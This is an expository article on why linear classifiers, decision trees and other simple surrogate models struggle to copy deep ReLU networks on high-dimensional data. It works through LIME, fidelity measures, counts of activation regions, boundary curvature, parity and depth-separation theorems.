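# Why linear classifiers and other simple surrogate models fail to match deep neural networks on high-dimensional data

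## What is a surrogate model, and how is it fitted to a neural network?

In machine learning, a surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complicated one, here a trained neural network called the *target network*. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum or a short series of yes-or-no tests, so a person can read all of it. People study it in the hope that what they find also holds for the target network. Engineers use the same term for models that approximate slow physical simulations, but those only have to be fast and accurate. A surrogate of a neural network also has to be readable, and most of the difficulty comes from this requirement.

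People want surrogate models partly because they often cannot inspect the original. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, note that a commercial clinical model is often available only through an interface that returns predictions. A regulator auditing such a model can only send in patient records and collect risk scores. Even when the internals are available, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, far more than a human can follow, as Christoph Molnar observes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning. Article 13 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* proposes simple surrogates as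 one way to comply.

A surrogate can also expose a bad model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, on 20 photographs picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw which patches of each photograph carried the most weight in a surrogate, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

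A surrogate can explain the target network only if it behaves like the network. A readable formula that computes something else may be worse than none, because people can mistake it for an explanation. It is hardest to tell whether a surrogate is close enough to the network when the input has many features, such as thousands of word counts or pixels, as is usual for deep networks.

### Networks, hyperplanes and trees

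A neural network takes in a list of numbers, the *features*, and passes them through layers of small computing units. A unit in the first layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest alone: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Take a unit with weights 1 and −3 and constant 0.5. For the input (4, 1) the sum is 4 − 3 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the unit outputs 1.5. For (2, 1) the sum is −0.5, and the unit outputs 0. A whole layer does this for many units at once:

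$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, each row of the matrix $W_1$ holds one unit's weights, and $b_1$ holds the constants. The next layer takes $h_1$ as its input in place of $x$, and each later layer likewise takes the output of the one before it. A network with several such layers is *deep*. The final layer computes one more weighted sum, and for a choice between two classes, a squashing function turns that sum into a probability $f(x)$. Without the ReLUs, the layers together could compute only a weighted sum of the features before the squashing function, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

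A classifier with two classes typically outputs "yes" where $f(x)$ is at least 0.5 and "no" elsewhere. Its *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to the other. With two features, the boundary is a curve that can be drawn on paper. With $d$ features, it is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions, which can't be drawn when $d$ is large.

A *linear classifier* has no hidden layers. It computes $w \cdot x = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$ and compares the sum with a threshold, so its boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line for two features, a plane for three, and the flat equivalent in higher dimensions. The model is easy to interpret because raising feature $j$ by one unit always changes the sum by $w_j, $ whatever the values of the other features. This property also severely limits what the model can compute.

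A *decision tree* sorts inputs by a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 75. As *ReasonX* (2026) describes it, each internal node holds a test, each leaf holds estimated class probabilities, and each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule that assigns a class to inputs meeting every condition along the path.

### Copying the whole network

A *global surrogate* is a copy meant to hold for all inputs of interest. To make one, a person runs a set of inputs through the target network and trains a linear classifier or a tree on the resulting input-output pairs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses $(X_s, f(X_s))$ for the surrogate's training data, where $f$ is the original model, trained on data $(X, y)$. The inputs $X_s$ may be the original ones or new ones, since the network returns an output for any input in the right format.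 Craven and Shavlik used this freedom as early as the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, where their algorithm TREPAN grows a decision tree by querying a trained network.

The surrogate is trained to predict the complex model's outputs rather than the true labels $y$, as Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Any ML Model?*. Their running example is a spam filter. Suppose the filter wrongly classes a dentist's reminder as spam. That email is then labelled "spam" in the surrogate's training data, and a surrogate that classed it as legitimate would count as mistaken.

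A good surrogate therefore reproduces the target's errors as well as its correct predictions. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, concludes that one has to assess how well a surrogate matches the target separately from how accurate it is about the world. For example, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that copied a network closely but predicted the data less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

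A surrogate can be trained on either the class that the network picks (a *hard label*, in Burger's terms) or the probability (a *soft target*). Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both become the hard label 1, so a surrogate trained on hard labels gets no information that the first case was nearly a toss-up.

### Copying the network near one input

Simpler surrogates generally match the target less well, as Renftle and colleagues point out. One way to ease this trade-off is to use a *local surrogate*, which has to match the target network only near one chosen input. A winding boundary that no straight line can follow may be nearly straight over a short stretch, as Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate with a two-dimensional example. The drawback is lower *coverage*, the share of inputs for which the simple description holds, and a surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny region may not be much use.

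The best-known local method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), comes from the same paper as the husky example. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the target model's outputs. LIME explains one prediction as follows.

1. Describe the input $x$ by components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. A list $x'$ of ones and zeros records which components are present.
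2. Perturb the input: switch off a random selection of components. This gives a new list $z'$ and a corresponding text or image $z$, with the words deleted or the patches greyed out.
3. Query the target network on $z$ and record $f(z)$, the probability of the class in question.
4. Give the sample a weight that depends on how close $z$ is to $x$.
5. After some thousands of samples, fit a linear model $g$ to the recorded outputs. Close samples count for more than distant ones, and at most $K$ components may have a non-zero coefficient.
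6. Read the coefficients. A positive one marks a component whose presence raises the probability of the class, a negative one a component whose presence lowers it.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation:

$$\min_{g \in G} \; \bigl[\, \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

The explanation is the model $g$, out of a family $G$ of readable models, that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible. In the standard version $G$ contains the linear models $g(z') = w \cdot z'$. The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which measures how badly $g$ misses the target $f$ near $x$, and $\pi_x$ is the measure of closeness that defines "near". Both have simple formulas:

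$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

$D$ is a distance between the original and the perturbed input, and the width $\sigma$ controls how fast a sample's weight falls with distance. At distance $\sigma$ a sample has about 37% of full weight, and at $2\sigma$ less than 2%. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalises complexity. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity when $g$ has more than $K$ non-zero coefficients. Finding the exact optimum under this limit is intractable, so LIME first picks $K$ components with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits the $K$ coefficients by least squares.

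Molnar's chapter on the method, *LIME*, works through a spam filter for YouTube comments. (The target there is a deep decision tree, but LIME would treat a neural network in the same way.) The comment reads "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" and has seven components, counting the smiley. Molnar measures closeness simply by the share of components that remain, so a variation with three deleted has weight 4/7, or 0.57. In the variations that Molnar prints, the spam probability is 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and 0.17 whenever it is missing. The fitted model gives "channel!" a coefficient of about 6.2, and gives "visit" and the smiley zero. (A probability cannot rise by 6, so the coefficient is presumably on the scale of *log-odds*, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$.)

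For tabular data, LIME draws new values for each feature from a normal distribution, and the Python version sets the kernel width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. Molnar knows of no good way to choose that width and regards this as the method's biggest problem. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that if the target is highly nonlinear even close to $x$, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They advised estimating how well the surrogate matches the target on the perturbed samples and showing the user the result.

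### Scoring the copy

*Fidelity* is the general name for how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the target network. It always refers to some stated set of inputs: the same surrogate can score well on one set and badly on another. Two measures are in common use. *Agreement* is the share of $n$ inputs on which surrogate and target choose the same class,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{class}_g(x_i) = \text{class}_f(x_i)\bigr]$$

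where the bracket counts as 1 if the classes match and 0 if they differ. The other measure, $R^2$, works on the numerical outputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x_i) - \bar f\,\bigr)^2}$$

The numerator sums the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator sums those of a constant model that always outputs $\bar f$, the target's average. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that does only as well as the constant model scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applies this measure to local surrogates, using samples generated around the input under study.

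Five inputs are enough to show how the measures differ. The first five rows contain probabilities of class 1, and the cut-off is 0.5.

| Input | Target network | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Agreement | | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| $R^2$ | | 0.85 | 0.26 |

Surrogate A picks the wrong class only on input 3, so its agreement is 4/5. Its squared errors add up to 0.07, and the target's squared deviations from its average of 0.54 add up to 0.452, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.07/0.452, or about 0.85. Surrogate B gets every class right but hardly tracks the probabilities. Someone who only needs to know which loan applications a network will reject might prefer B, while a doctor who reads the output as a risk would be much better off with A.

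Liu and Yang's audit gives an idea of the scores surrogates can reach on real data. They trained eight models to predict outcomes after a stroke from 25 clinical variables, planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, and had a large language model, GPT-6 Astra, write surrogates for all 32 using only queries to the models. The surrogates reached a mean $R^2$ of 0.976 on the log-odds for a later group of patients. The neural networks were the hardest of the four kinds of model to copy, at 0.941, although they were tiny by current standards, with one or two hidden layers of 8 to 32 units. An analyst's formula with 42 terms reached 0.925 on the same networks. The language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms across all the models, which is a lot for a model meant to be simple.

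Twenty-five features is a small number. Renftle and colleagues argue that a surrogate for a classifier that works on the raw pixels of an image will either have low fidelity or be almost as complex as the classifier itself.

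## What shape is a deep network's decision boundary?

A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, so how well it can copy a neural network depends on how flat the network's boundary is. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, and anyone who has the weights can work out its exact shape. The number of pieces can be enormous, but trained networks have far fewer than the theoretical maximum, and even a boundary with many pieces may be nearly flat if the creases are shallow.

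### Flat pieces and creases

A ReLU unit either passes its total on unchanged (the unit is "on") or outputs zero (it is "off"). Once it is settled which units are on, nothing nonlinear remains. Knauth (2020), in *The Self-Simplifying Machine*, gives a toy network with two features, three units in the first hidden layer and two in the second. For the input (2, 1), the totals in the first layer are

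$$z_1 = 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2 = 10, \qquad z_2 = -x_1 + x_2 - 1 = -2, \qquad z_3 = x_1 - 1 = 1$$

The second unit is off, so the layer's outputs $h_1, h_2, h_3$ are 10, 0 and 1. The second layer computes

$$u_1 = 2h_1 + h_2 - 5h_3 - 2 = 13, \qquad u_2 = 7h_2 - 4h_3 + 1 = -3$$

and the final score, before squashing, is $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) - 5 = 8$. The network answers "yes" when $s$ is positive. Now substitute the formulas for the units that are on and drop the units that are off. Two layers of arithmetic collapse into

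$$s = x_1 + 4x_2 + 2$$

The same formula holds for every input that switches the same units on and off. These inputs form an *activation region*. Each unit adds one linear inequality to the region's definition. For example, $u_2$ stays off here only while $x_1$ is at least 1.25. A region is therefore a convex polytope, a solid with flat sides and no dents, as Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*.

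Just to the left of $x_1 = 1.25$, the unit $u_2$ becomes active and the formula changes to $s = 17x_1 + 4x_2 - 18$. The two formulas agree on the dividing line, so the score does not jump, but the decision boundary, where $s = 0$, bends at about (1.25, −0.81). Its slope is −17/4 on the left of the line and −1/4 on the right. Someone who read the weights only on the right would conclude that the second feature matters four times as much as the first, although on the left the first matters about four times as much as the second.

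Larger networks work in the same way. With two hidden layers, the score inside a region is

$$s(x) = W_3 D_2\bigl(W_2 D_1 (W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\bigr) + b_3$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Inside a region these matrices are constant, and the whole expression multiplies out to one weighted sum. The inputs at which a first-layer unit switches form a hyperplane. For a unit in a later layer they form what Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe as a "bent hyperplane", which can change direction only where it meets the switching surface of a unit in an earlier layer.

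### A boundary with a million faces

A very small network can have a boundary with a great many pieces. Take

$$f(x) = |x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_d| - 1$$

where $f$ is again the score before squashing, so that the boundary lies where $f(x) = 0$. An absolute value needs two ReLU units, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For $x = 3$ the units output 3 and 0, and for $x = -3$ they output 0 and 3. One hidden layer of $2d$ units therefore computes $f$.

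With two features, the boundary is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). In the upper right quarter of the plane, both features are positive, so the formula is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and the boundary is the straight side from (1, 0) to (0, 1). In the upper left quarter, $x_1$ is negative, so the formula becomes $-x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and the side runs from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The other two quarters contain the remaining sides. A linear classifier's boundary has one flat face for any number of features, while this network's boundary has one for each combination of signs, or $2^d$ faces for $d$ features. Three features give an octahedron with eight triangular faces, ten features give 1,024 faces, and 20 features give 1,048,576 faces with 40 hidden units.

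The number of faces doesn't measure how hard the function is to understand. The formula for $f$ fits on one line, and the boundary is a single hyperplane in terms of the sizes $|x_1|, \dots, |x_d|$. It has a million faces only in terms of the original features, but a linear surrogate is normally given those features.

### How depth multiplies regions

The network above has only one hidden layer. With more layers, the number of regions can grow much faster. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) explains why by comparing a layer to a fold. A layer that turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(|x_1|, |x_2|)$ folds the plane along both axes, so all four quarters lie on top of one another. Whatever the later layers compute on the folded quarter applies to all four, just as one snip through folded paper leaves four holes. The next layer can fold the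 result again.

Since each of $N$ hidden units is either on or off, there can be at most $2^N$ regions. A network with $d$ features and a single hidden layer of $N$ units can reach at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{N}{j}$$

which is the largest number of parts into which $N$ hyperplanes can cut a $d$-dimensional space. For a network with $L$ hidden layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, all at least $d$, Montúfar and colleagues proved that some choice of weights gives at least

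$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_i}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}$$

regions. The product in front comes from the folds, and it grows exponentially with the number of layers. With one feature and ten layers of three units, the formula gives 78,732 pieces, while a single layer of the same 30 units can't have more than 31.

This advantage of depth depends on the input having few features. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) showed that with many features, a shallow network can have more regions than a deep one of the same total size, although both can still have exponentially many.

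### Regions in trained networks

All these figures describe the most regions that some choice of weights can produce, and training rarely arrives at such weights. Hanin and Rolnick had already pointed out in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that exponential growth requires "very special choices of weights and biases". In the later paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights, under mild conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

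$$\frac{(T N)^{d}}{d!}$$

when there are at least as many units as features. $T$ is a constant that does not depend directly on depth. They then tried to push the number up by training networks to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task on which extra regions should help. Their network had three layers of 32 units. The table sets its count beside the theoretical figures for two features and 96 units.

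| | Regions |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for any network with 96 units ($2^{96}$) | about $8 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Reachable with three layers of 32, by the formula of Montúfar and colleagues | at least 34,668,544 |
| Most that one layer of 96 can have | 4,657 |
| Hanin and Rolnick's network at the start of training | about 4,608 |

Training raised the count, but never to more than a small multiple of its starting value. In networks trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the count on planes through two training images and the origin also stayed close to half the square of the number of units.

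Hanin and Rolnick's result shows that depth adds far fewer regions than the folding construction suggests, but it doesn't imply that a trained image classifier has few regions in total. The number of features is an exponent in their bound, and if there are more features than units, the bound becomes $2^N$, which is no better than the ceiling. They also counted regions only on lines and planes.

A single line through the input space of a larger network can cross thousands of linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, devised a way to find every point along a line where a network's formula changes. They applied it to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The line from an all-black image to a test photograph crossed an average of 2,583 linear pieces in the smallest network and 14,065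 in the largest.

Regions are spread unevenly, and a surrogate mostly has to work where the data are. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) defined a density of regions near the data. They added a little random noise to the network's constants, measured how much crease surface fell inside a tiny ball around an input, divided by the ball's volume and averaged over the data. They proved that networks which learn low-dimensional internal features have a lower density by this measure. Humayun and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the number of regions near the data drops markedly late in training, as the network becomes harder to fool with small changes to the input, and Patel and Montúfar ran similar experiments. The formula at a data point may therefore hold over a wider area than the total number of regions suggests, but that area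 may still be smaller than a local surrogate's neighbourhood.

### How sharply the boundary bends

A decision boundary with many flat pieces can still be almost flat overall if neighboring pieces are nearly aligned. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) similarly cautions that counting the pieces ignores how long each one is and how they fit together. It therefore also matters how much the network's formula changes from piece to piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this between photographs and *adversarial* versions of them, which differ by a small change designed to make the network switch class. On average, the gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original photograph by more than 250%, so the formula changes sharply in at least these directions.

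Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the bending in all directions. They took two CIFAR-10 classifiers, LeNet and NiN, and found the nearest point $z$ on the decision boundary for each of 1,000 images. There they computed the curvature of the boundary along each direction $v$:

$$\kappa(z, v) = \frac{v^{T} H_F\, v}{\lVert v \rVert^2 \,\lVert \nabla F(z) \rVert}$$

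$F$ is the difference between the scores of the two classes that meet at the boundary, $\nabla F$ is its gradient, and $H_F$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short step of length $t$ along a hyperplane that touches the boundary at $z$, the gap between the two is about $\kappa t^2/2$. (A ReLU boundary is strictly flat between creases, so for such a network curvature only makes sense as bending averaged over a short distance.)

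The boundary's curvature was close to zero in most directions and substantial in a few. The curved directions were largely the same from one image to the next. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and Fawzi and colleagues extracted 200 common directions from 100 training images. The boundary was strongly curved along the leading ones, even near images not used in the extraction. Adversarial changes lay largely in the space spanned by these 200 directions. For LeNet, the part of the change in that space had 64% of the change's full length, compared with 25% for random noise.

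The boundary is flat in most of the 3,072 directions, but *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that the class scores barely change along these directions over a wide range of distances, and that ignoring them should not noticeably change the predicted classes. The networks use the curved directions to identify classes. Along some of them, the score for a class rises whichever way one moves, much as $|x|$ does. A linear score that rises one way has to fall the other way, so a hyperplane fits worst in the directions that most affect the predicted class.

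Fawzi and colleagues also tested linearity without calculating curvature. If a linear classifier puts several inputs in one class, it puts every weighted average of them in that class too. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a random weighted average of two images from the same class stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but averages of five or more usually did not. In one such network, the researchers also looked for unbroken paths within a class between pairs of its inputs, and found one for every pair in three sets of 1,000. Each class therefore appears to be one connected region with dents, which a linear classifier cannot produce.

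Other studies of curvature give what *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) calls a "mixed picture", with some finding flat boundaries and others finding highly curved transition regions. The studies may disagree partly over what counts as flat, since a boundary that bends in a few dozen directions out of thousands fits either description. Those few directions still have consequences, and *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found that a model with a locally flat boundary could not fully explain why one fixed change can fool a network on many different images, so it used curvature as well. The image classifiers in these measurements are small by current standards, and the results may not carry over to the largest networks.

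### Writing out the exact classifiers

Because a ReLU network is linear inside each region, one could compute the exact formula for the region containing an input instead of using an approximate surrogate. OpenBox, a method from Chu and colleagues, does this by applying the algebra of the toy example to a network of any size. It runs an input through the network, records which units are on, multiplies out the weights, and stores the resulting linear classifier with the inequalities that bound its region. It repeats this for the rest of the training data, adding an entry for each new on-off pattern.

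Chu and colleagues compared OpenBox with LIME on small networks that sort pictures of clothing, using 600 test pictures from each of two tasks. OpenBox reproduced every network prediction exactly. LIME's linear models were somewhat off on the task of separating ankle boots from bags, and far off on the harder task of separating coats from pullovers.

The list of classifiers was short because the networks were tiny. Ten hidden units can have at most 1,024 on-off patterns, and Chu and colleagues found 78 for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. In a version trained with constraints that favour few, non-negative weights, a single region contained more than 98% of the coat and pullover pictures, so one linear classifier described the network exactly on nearly all its training data. This is the most encouraging result for linear surrogates among the exact methods, but it comes from a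 very small network and an easy pair of classes.

For larger networks, a complete list of the pieces would be useless to a reader. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest network, the line from a black image to a photograph crossed 14,065 pieces. Each piece has its own weight for each of 3,072 pixel values, so listing the pieces on this one line would take about 43 million weights for each class score, plus the inequalities that define where each formula applies. Knauth found the same problem in a much smaller network, with two features and five layers of four units. He plotted its regions and described them as "confusing to interpret". A complete list is equivalent to the network but longer. A single entry is easier to handle, but it describes the network only inside its own region.

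Large language models are not piecewise linear, because they use smooth functions instead of ReLUs and multiply internal quantities together. Even so, Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extracted a nearly exact linear map for individual inputs. A language model turns each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers, then computes an output list that it uses to predict the next token. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes every nonlinear factor at its value for that text, and computes the linear map that remains. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, this map reproduced the output list with a relative error of about one in a million.

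This result is weaker than it sounds, as Swish, one of the smooth functions, shows. Swish multiplies a number by a factor that depends on that number: $\mathrm{Swish}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. At $x = 2$ the factor is 0.88, and freezing it gives the linear rule "multiply by 0.88". The rule returns the correct output, 1.76, at $x = 2$, but at $x = 1$ it returns 0.88, while the true value is 0.73. Its slope is wrong even at $x = 2$, where the slope of Swish is 1.09 rather than 0.88. So the coefficients of a frozen map may not show how the output would respond to a change in the input, which is usually what people want from a linear model. Golden acknowledges that the map changes drastically a short distance away, but argues that this matters less for language models, whose inputs are always sequences of tokens and never points in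 between.

The maps are also very large: in the Llama model with three billion parameters, each input token has its own 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, with about 9.4 million entries. Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", many of those directions corresponded to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden", but others had no clear connection to the prompt.

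## What can one linear classifier capture of a network over all inputs?

A linear formula that is exact in one activation region is usually wrong in the next. A global linear surrogate uses one set of weights for all inputs, so it is at best a compromise between the formulas for different regions. For some very small networks, even the best compromise captures almost nothing of what the network does. For networks trained on real data, it usually captures part of it, though sometimes only a small part.

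### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. For example, 0111 has parity 1 and 0110 has parity 0. A small network can compute parity exactly. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe one with a single hidden layer. Write $s = x_1 + \dots + x_d$ for the number of ones. The first hidden unit switches on if $s$ is at least 1, the second if $s$ is at least 2, and so on, and the output adds them up with alternating signs. For a string with three ones the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and for one with four ones it is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. ReLU units can do the same job, and $d$ of them are enough for $d$ bits:

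$$p(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots \pm 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-d+1)$$

Now fit a linear model to $p$ by least squares, with all $2^d$ strings equally likely. The bits are independent, so the best weight for bit $j$ is the covariance of $x_j$ and $p$ divided by the variance of $x_j$. Suppose there are at least two bits, and look only at the strings with $x_j = 1$. Flipping some other bit always changes the parity, so exactly half of these strings are odd. The same is true of the strings with $x_j = 0$. A single bit therefore carries no information about the parity, every covariance is zero, and so is every weight. The best linear model is the constant ½, and its $R^2$ is 0. (The sum of absolute values from the previous section also has an $R^2$ of 0 if the features are spread symmetrically around zero.)

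A linear classifier only has to choose the right class, and it can do slightly better than chance. For example, with two bits and $k = 1$, the rule "odd if $s$ is at least $k$, otherwise even" is right on 00, 01 and 10 and wrong on 11, so it agrees with the network on 75% of inputs.

For $d$ bits, count the strings the rule gets right and subtract those it gets wrong. There are $\binom{d}{m}$ strings with $m$ ones. Below the threshold the rule answers "even", so these strings contribute

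$$A = \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} (-1)^m \binom{d}{m} = (-1)^{k-1}\binom{d-1}{k-1}$$

The second equality comes from replacing each $\binom{d}{m}$ by $\binom{d-1}{m} + \binom{d-1}{m-1}$, after which everything but the last term cancels. The strings at or above the threshold contribute $A$ as well, because the alternating sum over all $m$ is $(1-1)^d = 0$ and the rule gives the opposite answer there. Right minus wrong is therefore $2A$. If $A$ is negative, swapping the two answers makes the difference positive. Since right plus wrong is $2^d$,

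$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^d}\binom{d-1}{k-1}$$

This is largest when $k$ is about half of $d$.

| Bits | Agreement at the best threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 10 | 62.3% |
| 100 | 54.0% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% |

Giving the bits unequal weights doesn't help. If two strings differ only in bit $j$, their parities differ, so a classifier that gives both the same answer is right on exactly one of them. To get more than half of all strings right, a classifier must often change its answer when a single bit flips, and this holds for every bit. A linear classifier changes its answer only across its hyperplane, and no hyperplane separates more of these pairs than a threshold on $s$ near the middle of its range. A network with 100 hidden units can therefore compute a function that the best linear surrogate predicts only slightly better than chance.

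The result depends on the inputs as well as on the network. If the strings never contained more than one 1, the parity would equal $s$, and a linear surrogate would be perfect.

### Functions that need depth

One hidden layer is enough to compute parity, so a surrogate with one could copy it. *Depth separation* results concern functions that a deep network computes with few units but a shallower one can approximate only with an enormous number. They matter here because a linear classifier is the shallowest kind of network, and adding a hidden layer may still leave it unable to approximate a deeper network with a practical number of units.

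Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, builds such functions by repetition. Two ReLU units can make a tent:

$$t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right)$$

Between 0 and 1, this function forms a tent, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Feeding the output through the same pair of units again gives two narrower tents, a third pass gives four, and ten passes give 512. Each pass folds the line in half, as in the folding described by Montúfar and colleagues. A network with ten layers of two units can therefore produce 512 tents, while a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs at least 1,023 units, one for each point where the slope changes.

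Suppose this network answers "yes" wherever its output is at least ½. Its answer changes 1,024 times between 0 and 1, which creates 1,025 stretches with a constant answer. A linear classifier changes its answer at most once. Telgarsky proved that if the target has $C_f$ stretches and the surrogate $C_g$, the surrogate is wrong throughout at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{2\,C_g}{C_f}\right)$$

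of the target's stretches. With $C_g = 2$ and $C_f = 1025$, that comes to 49.8%.

The full theorem covers any number of features and compares deep networks with moderately deep ones. For every $k$, there is a ReLU network with $2k^3 + 8$ layers and $3k^3 + 12$ units that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can match to within an average error of 1/64. At $k = 20$, the deep network has about 24,000 units, and a 20-layer network with a million units still can't match it that closely. Weighted sums of decision trees also fail to match it, unless the trees are even larger.

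The deeper networks in this construction compute extremely jagged functions, which arguably nobody would want to copy. Eldan and Shamir found a much less jagged function that depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A network with two hidden layers can approximate this kind of function. The first layer approximates the square of each feature, and adding these squares gives the squared distance. The second layer computes a function of that one number. The required width grows as a power of $d$, the number of features.

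A network with one hidden layer has no intermediate stage at which to compute the distance. Each unit's output varies along one direction and is constant in every direction perpendicular to it. A function of distance varies equally in every direction, and in a high-dimensional space a modest number of units covers only a tiny fraction of the directions. Eldan and Shamir proved that for their function and a suitable distribution of inputs, the average squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width is exponential in $d$. The function's slope grows only as a power of $d$, so extreme steepness does not explain this result.

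*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (2016) later extended the argument to a more ordinary example, deciding whether a point lies inside a ball. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) measures a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its units, and finds that a network with one hidden layer can then need exponentially large weights.

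### Choosing extra features in advance

Instead of a hidden layer, one could give the linear model more features, such as squares, products or thousands of random functions of the input. The surrogate is then

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} u_i f_i(x)$$

where someone fixes the functions $f_i$ in advance and fits only the weights $u_i$. With random functions, this is called a *random-feature* model. *Kernel methods* have the same form, with features that measure how similar $x$ is to each training example.

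Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that such models can fail on a single ReLU neuron, the simplest nonlinear network there is. Their inputs have $d$ independent, normally distributed features. For any way of drawing the functions $f_i$ that ignores the target, there is a neuron with the following property, apart from an exponentially small chance per feature: if the model's average squared error is at most 1/50, then

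$$r \cdot \max_i |u_i| \;\ge\; \frac{e^{c\,d}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. Either the number of features or the size of the weights has to be exponential in $d$.

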